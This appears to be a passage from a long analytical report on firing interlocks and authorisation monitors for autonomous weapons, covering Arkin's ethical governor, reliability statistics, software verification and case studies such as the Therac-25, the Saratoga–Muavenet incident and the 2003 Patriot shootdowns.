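The record applies only partly to weapons, because the aircraft measures its own position and compares it with a map of ground that doesn't move. An authorisation monitor must know which object is the target, and it usually gets this information from the targeting software it is meant to check. If the software reports track 14 in the wrong place, the monitor compares the wrong place with the token. Giving the monitor its own sensor would make it more independent, but also larger and harder to verify.

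The other difference is who should be able to override the system. A pilot can override Auto GCAS, according to Defence Blog, which makes sense because it exists to help the pilot. A fire-authorisation monitor exists partly to restrain its operator. If any operator could override it, only a rule would prevent unauthorised firing, so the override needs its own authorisation.

### Arkin's ethical governor

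Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a more ambitious monitor, which he called an ethical governor. He designed it on the assumption that somebody has already authorised lethal force, and it checks whether a particular shot would be lawful. The US Army funded a prototype, which Arkin built with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan.

The governor sits between the robot's control software and its weapons. When the control software proposes an attack, the governor turns sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". It checks these statements against two sets of coded constraints. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and obligations describe targets the mission requires the robot to attack. Like the token rule,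 the governor blocks a shot by default. It allows one only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does.

If a proposal passes, the governor calculates the harm it would cause. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that best balances destroying the target against harm to people and buildings nearby. It allows more harm for more important targets, and blocks the shot if every option exceeds the limit. Two people, each with a key, must approve any change to the constraints that encode the laws of war.

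Arkin's team tested the prototype on a simulated drone whose control software tried to attack every enemy target it recognised. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered at a funeral inside the permitted zone. The governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. In another, a convoy stood close to a hospital, a block of flats and a stationary taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but could still kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the attack because the rules permitted limited harm for that target.

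These scenarios show that a program can apply such constraints to a proposed attack and choose between weapons accordingly. The team made up the figures for blast radius and acceptable harm. The program got its facts about each scene from the simulation, so the scenarios did not test whether it could distinguish mourners from soldiers, or recognise a cemetery, using a camera.

Critics focused on that gap. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, argued that no available sensor could reliably distinguish civilians from combatants, and that the law does not define "civilian" precisely enough to program. If he is right, nobody can supply the facts the governor needs, even though its logic is correct.

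Arkin had acknowledged from the start that his design assumed accurate target recognition, which he expected engineers to achieve eventually. Until then, the governor offers some protection by requiring the perception system to rate its certainty about each identification. If the rating is below a set threshold, the robot does not fire, and it may move to get a better view. He has also argued that it is fair to compare the robot with human soldiers, who sometimes kill civilians out of fear or anger, whereas a robot with no need to protect itself can wait.

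The threshold works only if the system reports lower confidence when it is wrong. If it identifies a combine harvester as a tank with 97 per cent confidence, it will clear a 95 per cent threshold, and the governor will approve the attack because attacking a tank would be lawful. The comparison with soldiers is a reply to people who demand perfection, but it doesn't address Sharkey's objection, because a robot must be able to tell civilians from combatants before it can do so better than soldiers.

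Arkin's final report for the Army project was *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009). When asked whether the Pentagon would use the design, Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that you hand in such a project "and get little or no feedback". In an interview with Weng, he said he had later adapted the governor for health care.

### Whose consent the American precepts require

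The US precepts deal with permission more than with lawfulness. The precept on consent allows a weapon to be released if a human consents, or if a "control entity" consents under criteria that the operator has set or verified beforehand, such as location and time. A control entity can be a person or a program. Software may therefore give the last consent before firing under such criteria, although the U.S. Department of Defense prefers human control of that decision.

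Other precepts narrow this by limiting an autonomous system to selecting and attacking targets that an authorised human has predefined. If the system recommends a person as a target, the human operator must make the final decision. The department also bars artificial intelligence from controlling the hardware that releases energy, such as bomb racks and rocket-motor circuits, and advises keeping the controls for firing separate from those for searching and identifying. These provisions are easiest to meet together if the consenting program is ordinary code that applies fixed rules, and any learned software only finds and recommends targets.

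Programmes can depart from the precepts, but they should record an engineering reason for each departure and get approval from the official responsible for accepting the risk. A weapon can therefore enter service with only one firing message if that official approves the departure.

### The Therac-25

Accidents with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, are one reason for requiring safeguards beyond the main program. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and at least three of the patients died of their injuries.

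The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam or use a far stronger one to produce X-rays. For X-rays, a turntable had to place a metal target and a filter in the beam's path. If the strong beam was on without them in place, the patient received many times the intended dose. The earlier Therac-20 prevented this with independent circuits and mechanical interlocks. On the Therac-25, the company left much of this protection to software.

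Two software faults defeated the checks. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The software missed the correction because it was still setting the magnets, so the screen showed the new treatment while parts of the machine kept the old settings. In Yakima, Washington, the software checked the turntable's position only when a certain variable was not zero. The program added one to the variable on each pass, but the variable could hold only 256 values, so every 256th pass returned it to zero. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the software skipped the check and the beam came on. If the software had blocked the beam by default until the check passed, skipping the check would have kept the beam off.

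The Therac-20 also contained the first of these faults. At a teaching centre in Chicago, students typing in unusual settings kept blowing the machine's fuses and tripping its circuit breakers. After the Texas accidents, a physicist at the centre traced the trouble to the same programming error. Nobody had been hurt because the hardware had been catching the error.

Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who later investigated the accidents, found that the manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis had left out software errors. In fuze design, by contrast, an analyst may assume that the software fails every time. The eventual corrections included an independent hardware circuit to shut off the beam and a separate sensor for the turntable. A weapon would repeat the arrangement that failed if its token check ran on the same computer as its targeting and that computer could close every break in the firing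 circuit by itself.

### How MIL-STD-882E grades software

The American military's general safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, makes developers include software in the analysis. It covers autonomous weapons explicitly, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing. Developers grade each software function by how much control it has over a hazard and by how bad the resulting accident could be. The two together give a criticality index, where 1 demands the most work. For accidents that could kill, the grades are:

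| Control category | What the software can do | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Control dangerous hardware with no chance for anything else to detect a fault and intervene | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Control dangerous hardware, but with time for an independent safeguard to intervene | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issue commands that a person or another system must complete, with several independent safeguards | 2 |
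| 4. Influential | Supply safety-related information that an operator does not need in order to avoid an accident | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | Nothing that affects safety | 5 |

At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and then run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 omits the code analysis, and index 3 also omits the design analysis. Index 4, which applies to less serious accidents, requires only safety tests. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives further guidance on these tasks.

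Targeting software that can fire a missile by itself falls into category 1. Adding a monitor that can veto the shot in time moves the software to category 2, but the index stays at 1 because an accident could still kill someone. The index falls to 2 only if the launcher also needs a command from another person or system to complete the shot, with independent safeguards as backup. A monitor therefore reduces the required verification less under the standard than in the Simplex architecture, where a good monitor removes the need to verify the advanced controller at all.

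That is a problem for learned software, whose behaviour depends mostly on millions of numerical parameters that a reviewer cannot read as code. The U.S. Department of Defense makes clear that using artificial intelligence does not reduce the rigour that MIL-STD-882E requires, and suggests confining learned behaviour within fixed limits that engineers can verify. The index determines only how much work developers must do, and completing that work does not give the program's failure rate.

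## How reliable are interlocks, and how can that be shown?

A failure rate of one in a million can describe very different locks, depending on whether engineers count failures per munition over its whole life, per accident, or per demand, meaning each time the lock has to block a shot. Suppose the targeting software in an uncrewed vehicle issues one improper fire command a year, and the vehicle's lock fails on one demand in 1,000. An army with one such vehicle would expect a false release every 1,000 years, while an army with 500 would expect one every two years.

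### The published targets

American standards set numerical limits for fuzes and nuclear weapons. The fuze limits in this table come from *MIL-STD-1316E*, the 1998 edition. Redington cites the current edition and lists the same figures. The nuclear limits come from the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*.

| Failure | Period or condition | Limit | Counted per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuze arms or explodes | Before anyone intentionally starts the arming sequence | 1 in 1 million | Fuze |
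| Fuze arms | Before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | Fuze |
| Fuze explodes | Before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 1 million | Fuze |
| Fuze arms | Between leaving the tube and reaching a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | Fuze |
| Nuclear detonation | Normal conditions, before the enabling and arming signals | 1 in 1 billion | Weapon lifetime |
| Nuclear detonation | Abnormal conditions, before the enabling signals | 1 in 1 million | Accident or exposure |
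| Nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT | The weapon's high explosive goes off at one point | 1 in 1 million | Such an event |

The one-in-a-million limit on a fuze's chance of failure covers the whole period from the factory to the deliberate start of arming, including years in storage. If an army has a million fuzes, each exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 per cent. The period covered mattered even more for nuclear weapons. In the 1960s, officials had to decide whether a limit of one in a million applied to each year or to a weapon's whole life. With roughly 30,000 American weapons at the time, a yearly limit would have allowed an accidental detonation about every 33 years.

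The fuze limit grew out of a calculation about two safety features. Gladstone (2003), in *The One-in-One-Million Design Safety Requirement Revisited*, quotes the minutes of a 1965 meeting at Picatinny Arsenal, a US Army weapons centre. The participants wanted a reasonably good chance that firing the whole stockpile of an item would kill nobody on their own side. They reasoned that two independent safety features could each fail once in 2,500 times and together still meet a limit of one failure in five million. Gladstone acknowledges that the one-in-a-million limit is far below other risks in military life. His explanation is that soldiers accept being shot at but not being injured when their own weapons fail.

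The limit on false refusals is much looser for the same devices. Fowler gives the usual requirement as 99.5 per cent reliability after 20 years in service, which allows one device in 200 to fail to work when it should. Fuze designers therefore tolerate about 5,000 times as many failures to work as failures to stay safe.

These limits are targets, and showing on paper that a weapon meets them is different from measuring its failure rate. *MIL-STD-1316E* requires developers to calculate the failure rate, but to verify it by test and analysis only "to the extent practical". *Nuclear weapon safety* reports that when an expert panel reviewed an earlier American nuclear stockpile, most of the weapons needed modification to meet the modern criteria, and some lacked the data for a credible analysis. The Department of Defense now states that all US warheads meet the criteria. For a limit of one in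 a billion per lifetime, that statement has to rest on analysis, because nobody will observe a billion weapon lifetimes.

None of the figures in the table measures how well a weapon checks permission. The strictest fuze limit applies only until somebody intentionally starts the arming sequence, and the nuclear limits for normal and abnormal conditions apply only until the enabling signals are given. These limits therefore don't cover a launch that happens because an intruder or a faulty console sends a properly formed command. The Department of Defense's 2007 safety guide for uncrewed systems covers control of weapons, but the department deliberately wrote its precepts as general goals that designers can meet in many ways.

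### What two locks achieve together

Suppose a launcher can fire only if two locks both open, and each lock wrongly opens on one demand in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will wrongly open on the same demand one time in a million (0.001 × 0.001).

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each lock's failures have a cause that also disables the other lock. The calculation becomes:

```
shared failures      0.05 × 0.001        = 50.0 in a million
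separate failures    (0.95 × 0.001)²     =  0.9 in a million
total                                    ≈ 51  in a million
```

The false-release rate is about 51 times higher, although each lock is as good as before. Better parts help less than a designer might expect. If each lock fails once in 10,000 demands, the rate falls to about 5 in a million, whereas with independent locks it would fall to one in 100 million. Adding a third lock exposed to the same shared cause barely changes the rate, because a shared failure disables all three. Cutting the proportion of failures that are shared from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, with the original parts, lowers the rate to 11 in a million.

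The 5 per cent is only an illustration, but designers can easily introduce common-cause failures. Fowler describes two logic circuits on one chip that fail together when the chip loses its ground connection, and two transistors that fail in the same heat. He regards such a failure as no better than a single fault that disables the whole device. *MIL-STD-1316E* requires that a fuze's safety system not be susceptible to common-mode failures. Fowler considers total independence impossible, which would mean that designers can only approach that requirement.

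The second lock also increases the number of valid commands that are blocked. If each lock wrongly blocks 1 per cent of valid commands, independently of the other, the pair lets through 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01 per cent. Out of 10,000 valid commands, the pair blocks 199, compared with 100 for a single lock.

Using three locks and requiring any two to agree would improve this. If the locks fail independently, the vote would wrongly release about three times in a million demands and refuse about 0.03 per cent of valid commands. However, the weapon then depends on the part that counts the votes, and a cause that affects all three locks still defeats the system, as it does with two locks.

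### How far testing can go

If a lock fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, any value of *p* that would make that result less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can therefore conclude, at that confidence, that the failure rate is below about one in 100. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million trials, which would last 5.7 years at one trial a minute, day and night. If the lock fails once during the test, they need about 4.7 million trials to show the same rate.

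Many tests of a safe-and-arm device leave it unusable. Fowler put the price of the cheapest devices at about $500 in 1999, so three million would have cost $1.5 billion. In practice, the manufacturer checks that every unit functions, and an independent laboratory exposes a sample of 15 units from each lot to extreme conditions. Fowler admits that 15 units are too few to describe a lot statistically. Even if they all pass, up to 18 per cent of the lot could be defective at the same level of confidence.

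The Navy relies instead on sound design and close control of manufacture, but a manufacturing mistake can go undetected despite both. Fowler describes a technician who accidentally hardened the surface of a launch latch during heat treatment and did not report the error. The hardening left cracks too small to see easily. The unit passed all the standard fuze tests, but the latch later broke in drop and safety tests.

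Fowler counted more than 175,000 Mark Series devices with no safety failure, a much larger sample than any of these. If each device's service counts as one trial, this implies a failure rate below about 17 in a million. That is strong evidence of good design, but it does not demonstrate that the one-in-a-million target was met.

Fowler tries to avoid this problem by testing each lock separately. Showing that a lock fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes only about 3,000 trials without a failure, and multiplying the rates of two such locks gives one in a million. But separate tests don't show whether the locks fail independently, because the locks in the example with shared failures would do just as well in them as locks with no shared failures. Testers would have to try those two locks together about 59,000 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a joint failure. Showing that joint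 failures are rarer than one in a million would still take about three million trials, the number that Fowler's method was meant to avoid.

### Why software is harder to measure

Software fails when it meets an input or a sequence of events that its programmers handled wrongly, not because it wears out, so its failure rate depends on how often those conditions arise in use. The Therac-25's software had a fault that skipped a check on every 256th pass. A tester who kept pressing the machine's button at random moments, with the turntable out of position, would probably have found the fault within 770 attempts. The difficulty was in thinking to test that combination, not in running enough tests.

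Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish the failure rates required of software on which lives depend, such as aircraft control software. A common target in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show that a single computer meets this target, testers would have to run it without failure for more than 300,000 years.

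Butler and Finelli also examine reliability growth models, which predict how a program will behave later from how the gaps between failures lengthen as programmers find and fix faults. They conclude that these models still need too much testing. Another proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions outvote a faulty one. Butler and Finelli object that this assumes the versions fail independently, and that no experiment can justify the assumption at such low failure rates.

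Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what an assessor may reasonably believe. In one of their results, an assessor with no strong prior opinion who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. Other evidence, such as good engineering practice or a model of the system's structure, can raise confidence, but they argue that all of it together still falls well short of the confidence that ultra-reliable systems need.

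In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), a UK defence scientist, argues for quantifying software reliability where possible, because the figures help to show that a system's risks are as low as reasonably practicable. He argues that engineers can obtain these figures in at least one meaningful case, but doubts that they can in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require them, and a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

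The two positions are compatible because the difficulty of demonstrating reliability depends on the failure rate required. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, accepts that science can justify claims of relatively modest reliability. Testing can show that a token check fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and a computer can run thousands of such checks in seconds. Those trials are informative only if the mix of late messages, clock errors and lost tracks resembles what the weapon will meet in use, because even a very large number of easy cases shows very little about hard ones.

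### Evidence other than testing

Fault trees let engineers combine what they know about individual parts. The analyst starts from an accident, such as a missile leaving the launcher without a valid token, and works back to the failures that could cause it. If several failures must all occur, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided they are independent. If any one is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities and subtracts the overlap. Redington warns that skipping the subtraction can give impossible results, such as a 150 per cent chance of at least one head when three people each flip a coin. He is just as wary of a tree that depends on probabilities below one in a trillion.

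The numbers for individual parts in a fault tree often come from conservative engineering judgement or a handbook of electronic failure rates. Redington regards the tree's main purpose as showing that no single failure can defeat the design, and rough numbers are good enough for that. But the tree can only include causes that somebody thought of. In one of his examples, certified components failed because somebody had marked them with the word "pass". Ostar-Exel and Picinic list an American test procedure for fuze fault trees as still in preparation.

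Formal proof can cover cases that no tester would think to try. An engineer writes a requirement as a mathematical statement, for instance that the program never allows a shot after the token expires. A proof tool checks the statement against a model of the program for every possible input. This method suits a token check because the check only compares a few values. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that formal verification is manageable only if designers plan the system for it. They add that reliability analysis needs a small number of parts with simple interactions.

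A proof assumes that the requirement is right and that the real computer behaves like the model. Suppose the engineers require the launch, instead of the predicted impact, to come before the permission expires. They could prove that the program meets this requirement, and a missile could still land after the permission had expired. The proof also would not cover a clock that runs slow or a track number that has moved from a tank to a lorry.

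Diverse designs are meant to reduce shared failures. A software error will not jam a mechanical switch, for example, although a fire may destroy both the switch and the computer running the software. Two programs written separately can still fail together, because programmers can find the same parts of a problem difficult. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Across a million test inputs, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

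Bev Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby found a case in which assessors can multiply two probabilities without assuming that two programs fail independently. The case pairs a complex channel with one so simple that it may contain no relevant faults. Assessors test the complex channel to find its failure rate, say one in 1,000 demands, and judge the chance that the simple channel has any relevant fault, say one in 100. The pair's failure rate is at most the product, one in 100,000, because a simple channel with no such faults blocks the bad command however difficult the situation.

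In a weapon, a runtime monitor could be the simple channel. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes the calculation as pure arithmetic that any engineer can do. The figure of one in 100 is harder to justify, because it is a degree of confidence in one particular program and comes partly from judgement. The assessors' doubts about the two channels may also be linked, for example if both channels rely on the same mistaken requirement.

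Periodic checks find faults that develop after a lock is built. A switch that has stuck closed causes no trouble until it has to block a shot, so the fault can stay hidden for years. Suppose a switch sticks on average once in 100,000 hours, and a technician tests it at regular intervals and replaces it if it has failed. The chance that it is stuck at a random moment is about half the test interval divided by 100,000 hours, which is about 4.4 per cent with a yearly test and 0.08 per cent with a weekly one. With these parts, the one-in-1,000 lock from the earlier example could therefore need a weekly check.

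This assumes that the test detects the fault and does not cause a new one. Testing also requires access to the part. A crew can turn the key on a ship and confirm that the circuit opens, but a safe-and-arm device works only once, and Fowler notes that the Navy cannot readily recall it for testing after delivery.

### Is hardware always more reliable than software?

Simple hardware has advantages as a final interlock. A metal barrier has few ways to fail, and engineers have long experience with similar barriers. Software gives less reason for confidence because, as the National Academies warn, even an organisation with the very best process can produce seriously flawed software. Fowler points out that if a fuze took both of its launch signals from the missile's guidance computer, the computer would have to meet the one-in-a-million limit, which he considers too expensive in most cases.

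But hardware fails too, as the cracked latch and the reportedly sheared pin in the gun at Lohatla show. Metal corrodes and switches stick, while a correct program stays correct as long as its code, the computer and the conditions of use don't change. When fuze analysts assume that software always fails, they are simplifying the analysis, not reporting a measured failure rate.

Hardware can also be as complicated as software. Designers program the logic devices in an electronic fuze, so these devices can contain design errors too. Fowler points out that mistakes are very hard to find in memory chips that a manufacturer programs one at a time. Most software errors are also present in every copy, so one unexpected date could affect a whole fleet at once. Worn switches usually fail at different times, although a badly treated batch of latches may fail together.

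The reliability of a simple lock is easier to demonstrate than that of a complex one, whether the lock is hardware or software. A short program that compares six values may be easier to verify than an elaborate electromechanical device. A plain switch still has the advantage of not needing a processor, clock or memory chip.

### What the public record leaves out

Fowler's count of Mark Series devices appears to be the most informative public figure on failures in the field. It ends in 1999 and covers devices that detect a real launch. No comparable count appears to be public for locks that check permission, such as the key on an Aegis ship, the code lock on a nuclear weapon or the software that checks a token. Armed forces may hold such figures in their malfunction reports.

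Accident reports alone cannot establish how often interlocks fail. The inquiry into the Lohatla accident identified a broken part, but calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many guns were in service and how often their safeguards had to work. To judge the reliability of an authorisation lock, an outsider would need to know how many improper commands it received, how many of those it let through, and how many valid commands it refused.

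Improper commands are especially easy to miss when an interlock blocks them, because nothing follows that anyone has to investigate. For example, nobody traced the Therac-20's blown fuses to the programming error until after the accidents in Texas.

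## How do interlocks compare with operator procedures?

An operator procedure is a set of steps that a crew must follow in order, such as removing a missile's firing plug before a drill. A commander can change a procedure in an afternoon, whereas redesigning an interlock may take years. But a procedure prevents an unauthorised shot only if the crew follows it, so the comparison depends first on how often crews fail to follow procedures.

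### How often people skip a step

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations have long needed numbers for human mistakes. In a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Swain and Guttmann estimated how likely a worker is to leave out any one step of a task:

| How the worker uses the written procedure | Chance of omitting a given step |
|---|---|
| Ticks off each step, ten steps or fewer | 1 in 1,000 |
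| Ticks off each step, more than ten steps | 3 in 1,000 |
| Reads but does not tick, ten steps or fewer | 3 in 1,000 |
| Reads but does not tick, more than ten steps | 1 in 100 |
| Has the procedure but works from memory | 5 in 100 |

These figures rest heavily on expert judgement. Swain and Guttmann estimated that most of them could be off by a factor of three in either direction, and the last by a factor of five. Even so, the rates are far above the one-in-a-million limit for fuzes. A crew that ran 300 drills a year from a long list, ticking off every step, would omit a particular step about once a year. The handbook assumes that a second person checking routine work misses about one error in ten.

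Pressure from a superior can make people break a rule they remember. In a 1966 study by Charles Hofling and colleagues, a man telephoned 22 hospital nurses, claimed to be a doctor they had never met, and told each to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on the box of an unfamiliar drug. Hospital rules forbade such orders by telephone, but 21 of the nurses set out to obey before an observer stopped them. When Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues, only two of 18 were ready to comply. Both studies were small and neither involved weapons, but the difference suggests that people are much more likely to resist a bad order when they understand the danger and can consult colleagues.

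An interlock switch blocks a bad order regardless of rank or urgency, unless the person giving the order also holds the key. A circuit or short program can check its conditions in a fraction of a second, while reading an order back and waiting for a reply takes several seconds. With an authorisation lock, most of the delay comes from waiting for a person to decide.

Human error still affects interlocks, because people open and close most of them. Suppose a safety switch fails mechanically once in a million demands, but after one drill in 100 the crew forgets to return it to safe and leaves it that way until the next drill. The switch will then be off safe about 1 per cent of the time, and making it more mechanically reliable would barely change that figure.

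### The *Saratoga* and the *Muavenet*, 1992

Shortly after midnight on 2 October 1992, during a NATO exercise in the Mediterranean, the American aircraft carrier *Saratoga* fired two Sea Sparrow missiles at the Turkish destroyer *Muavenet*, about three miles away. The missiles hit the bridge, killing five people, including the captain, and seriously injuring 13. The account in Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* draws on the US Navy's court of inquiry.

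An officer in the ship's combat centre had arranged a simulated attack at short notice, but nobody told the missile crew that it was a simulation. Supervisors woke the sailors at about 23:30 and urged them to hurry. Only a sailor at a targeting console in the combat centre could speak to both the officers and the two men at the launcher. At 23:53 he asked permission to "arm and tune" the missiles. The crew had learned in training that these words meant a real engagement, but the two officers who approved the request did not know this.

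One of the men at the launcher asked whether this was a real firing. The console operator said it was, without checking with the officers. Ten minutes later the missiles had been launched, and the officer who had given the order to fire was insisting that it was an exercise.

The launcher had several locks. A sailor had to move switches from "inhibit" to "arm" and turn plugs from "safe" to "operate", and another had to press a button marking the shot as authorised. The crew took these steps deliberately because they believed they had an order. The locks confirmed that the men at the launcher meant to fire, but they did not check whether the officers intended a launch.

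The court of inquiry found no error by the man who pressed the fire button. It blamed poor briefing, inconsistent terms, and the lack of a pre-drill checklist for confirming that the weapons could not fire. It also recommended equipment that would let the officers in the combat centre veto a launch, but a veto would have helped only if they had noticed that the launcher was live. Requiring the officer in charge to turn a key for a real shot would have been a stronger safeguard, because he thought he was running a drill and would have had no reason to turn it.

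### The Hsiung Feng III, 2016

Taiwan's Hsiung Feng III supersonic anti-ship missile has a removable safety connector that completes its firing line. On 1 July 2016, the crew of a corvette docked at the Zuoying naval base were preparing for a readiness test. The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, reconstructed what happened in its *調查報告* ("Investigation Report").

The drill needed two connectors, one for each of the ship's two missile simulators. The weapons officer drew five from the armoury without recording them. Sailors fitted two connectors to the simulators and two to live missiles. When a display panel on the firing console malfunctioned, they removed all four and left them in the radar room. Petty Officer Kao Chia-chun found them there and refitted them with no officer present.

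After the repair, Kao's chief told him to load two simulated targets, and then left. Kao had slept for about four hours. Alone at the console, which was still in combat mode, he practised the firing sequence. He chose a type of attack in which several missiles arrive together, and the system automatically selected number 1, a simulator, and number 3, a live missile. The live missile went through a fishing boat, killing the captain, Huang Wen-chung, and injuring three of the crew, according to Chen's *MND explains cause of missile incident*.

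The rules required two people for these tests, and the console had to be in training mode when it was linked to the missiles. The rules also allowed a connector on a live missile only when a test needed it, in test mode and under supervision. By breaking all of these rules, the crew removed both safeguards built into the equipment: the open firing line and the console's training mode.

Navy practice contributed to this, as well as one man's tiredness. The Control Yuan found that ten of the 12 ships in the class drew two connectors for their readiness tests. The other two ships drew four or five and fitted some to live missiles, to show that the whole system was ready. Examiners passed those ships in 2014 and 2015. The navy had dropped a requirement for simulators and training mode when it revised the scoring sheet. Nearly six years after it began fitting the missile to these ships, it still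 had no drill manual for it. If the simulator connectors had been shaped so that they could not fit a live missile, the firing line would have stayed disconnected whatever the crew believed about the test.

### The BrahMos, 2022

On 9 March 2022 an Indian Air Force unit accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which came down near the Pakistani city of Mian Channu. Nobody was hurt, but a government lawyer later told a court that the launch could have led to war, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. India's account of the accident has changed, and one of the officers involved disputes it.

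The defence ministry first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). That August, the air force said three officers had departed from standard procedure and the government had dismissed them, according to TRT World's *India sacks officers for accidental firing of missile into Pakistan*.

This lock also relied on connectors, called combat connectors, which join the missiles to a junction box on their mobile launcher. The air force says its procedure required the crew to disconnect all of them before the launcher moved off in a convoy. According to its reply to the Delhi High Court, reported by The Economic Times, the convoy commander did not make sure they were disconnected. The air force also says the combat crew knew the connectors were attached and failed to stop the launcher's commander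 from firing.

One of the dismissed officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, told the court that the procedure did not make clear who should disconnect the missiles after a condition check, according to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024). He also alleged that two other officers had overridden on-screen warnings, including a bright red one about the danger of firing a live weapon. The air force denied this and called his allegations against the more senior of the two baseless. The full findings of the court of inquiry do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check either account. If Sharma is right about the screen, the launcher needed an interlock, because an operator could dismiss the warning and carry on.

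### When the crew trusts the machine

None of those crews relied on software to identify a target. Crews that do rely on it can also fall into automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always correct. Half the students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those with only the gauges. When the aid made a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

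Experience reduces people's tendency to follow wrong automated advice but does not remove it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience got about 80 per cent right when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20 per cent right and the most experienced 46 per cent.

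Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments closer to the use of weapons. Volunteers saw a rapid series of aerial images, decided whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and chose whether to launch a simulated drone strike. A robot then gave its own answer, which the volunteers did not know was random. When it contradicted them, they usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent. The volunteers were not soldiers and no one could die, so the size of the effect in a real unit is uncertain.

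Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly wary of it. Those who knew a little were most prone to automation bias, which levelled off as knowledge increased. A short familiarisation course could therefore leave a crew more trusting of AI than no course would, though the survey did not test military training.

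If the operator approves whatever label appears on the screen, a lock that waits for human approval mainly adds a delay.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. It has a semi-automatic mode, in which the crew orders each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires at qualifying targets unless the crew intervenes. In a 2017 essay for CNAS, a Washington think tank, the Army psychologist John Hawley described Patriot as one of the first American systems to use lethal autonomy in combat. Hawley first worked on the system in the late 1970s. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

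The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew saw a missile symbol heading straight at them. The British board of inquiry's findings, in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), show how several safeguards failed together.

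The software identified missiles partly by their flight path, using criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. A descending Tornado met these criteria. The system also used identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radio signal prompts a friendly aircraft to reply with a code. The Tornado did not reply to the encrypted signal, probably because its transponder had lost power, and the cockpit gave no warning of that fault. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted codes, but the battery had not loaded them.

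The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, so they had limited information about other aircraft nearby. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. They fired at the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

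An authorisation interlock would not have prevented the Tornado shootdown, because the people entitled to approve the shot did so. US Central Command found that the crew that fired had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

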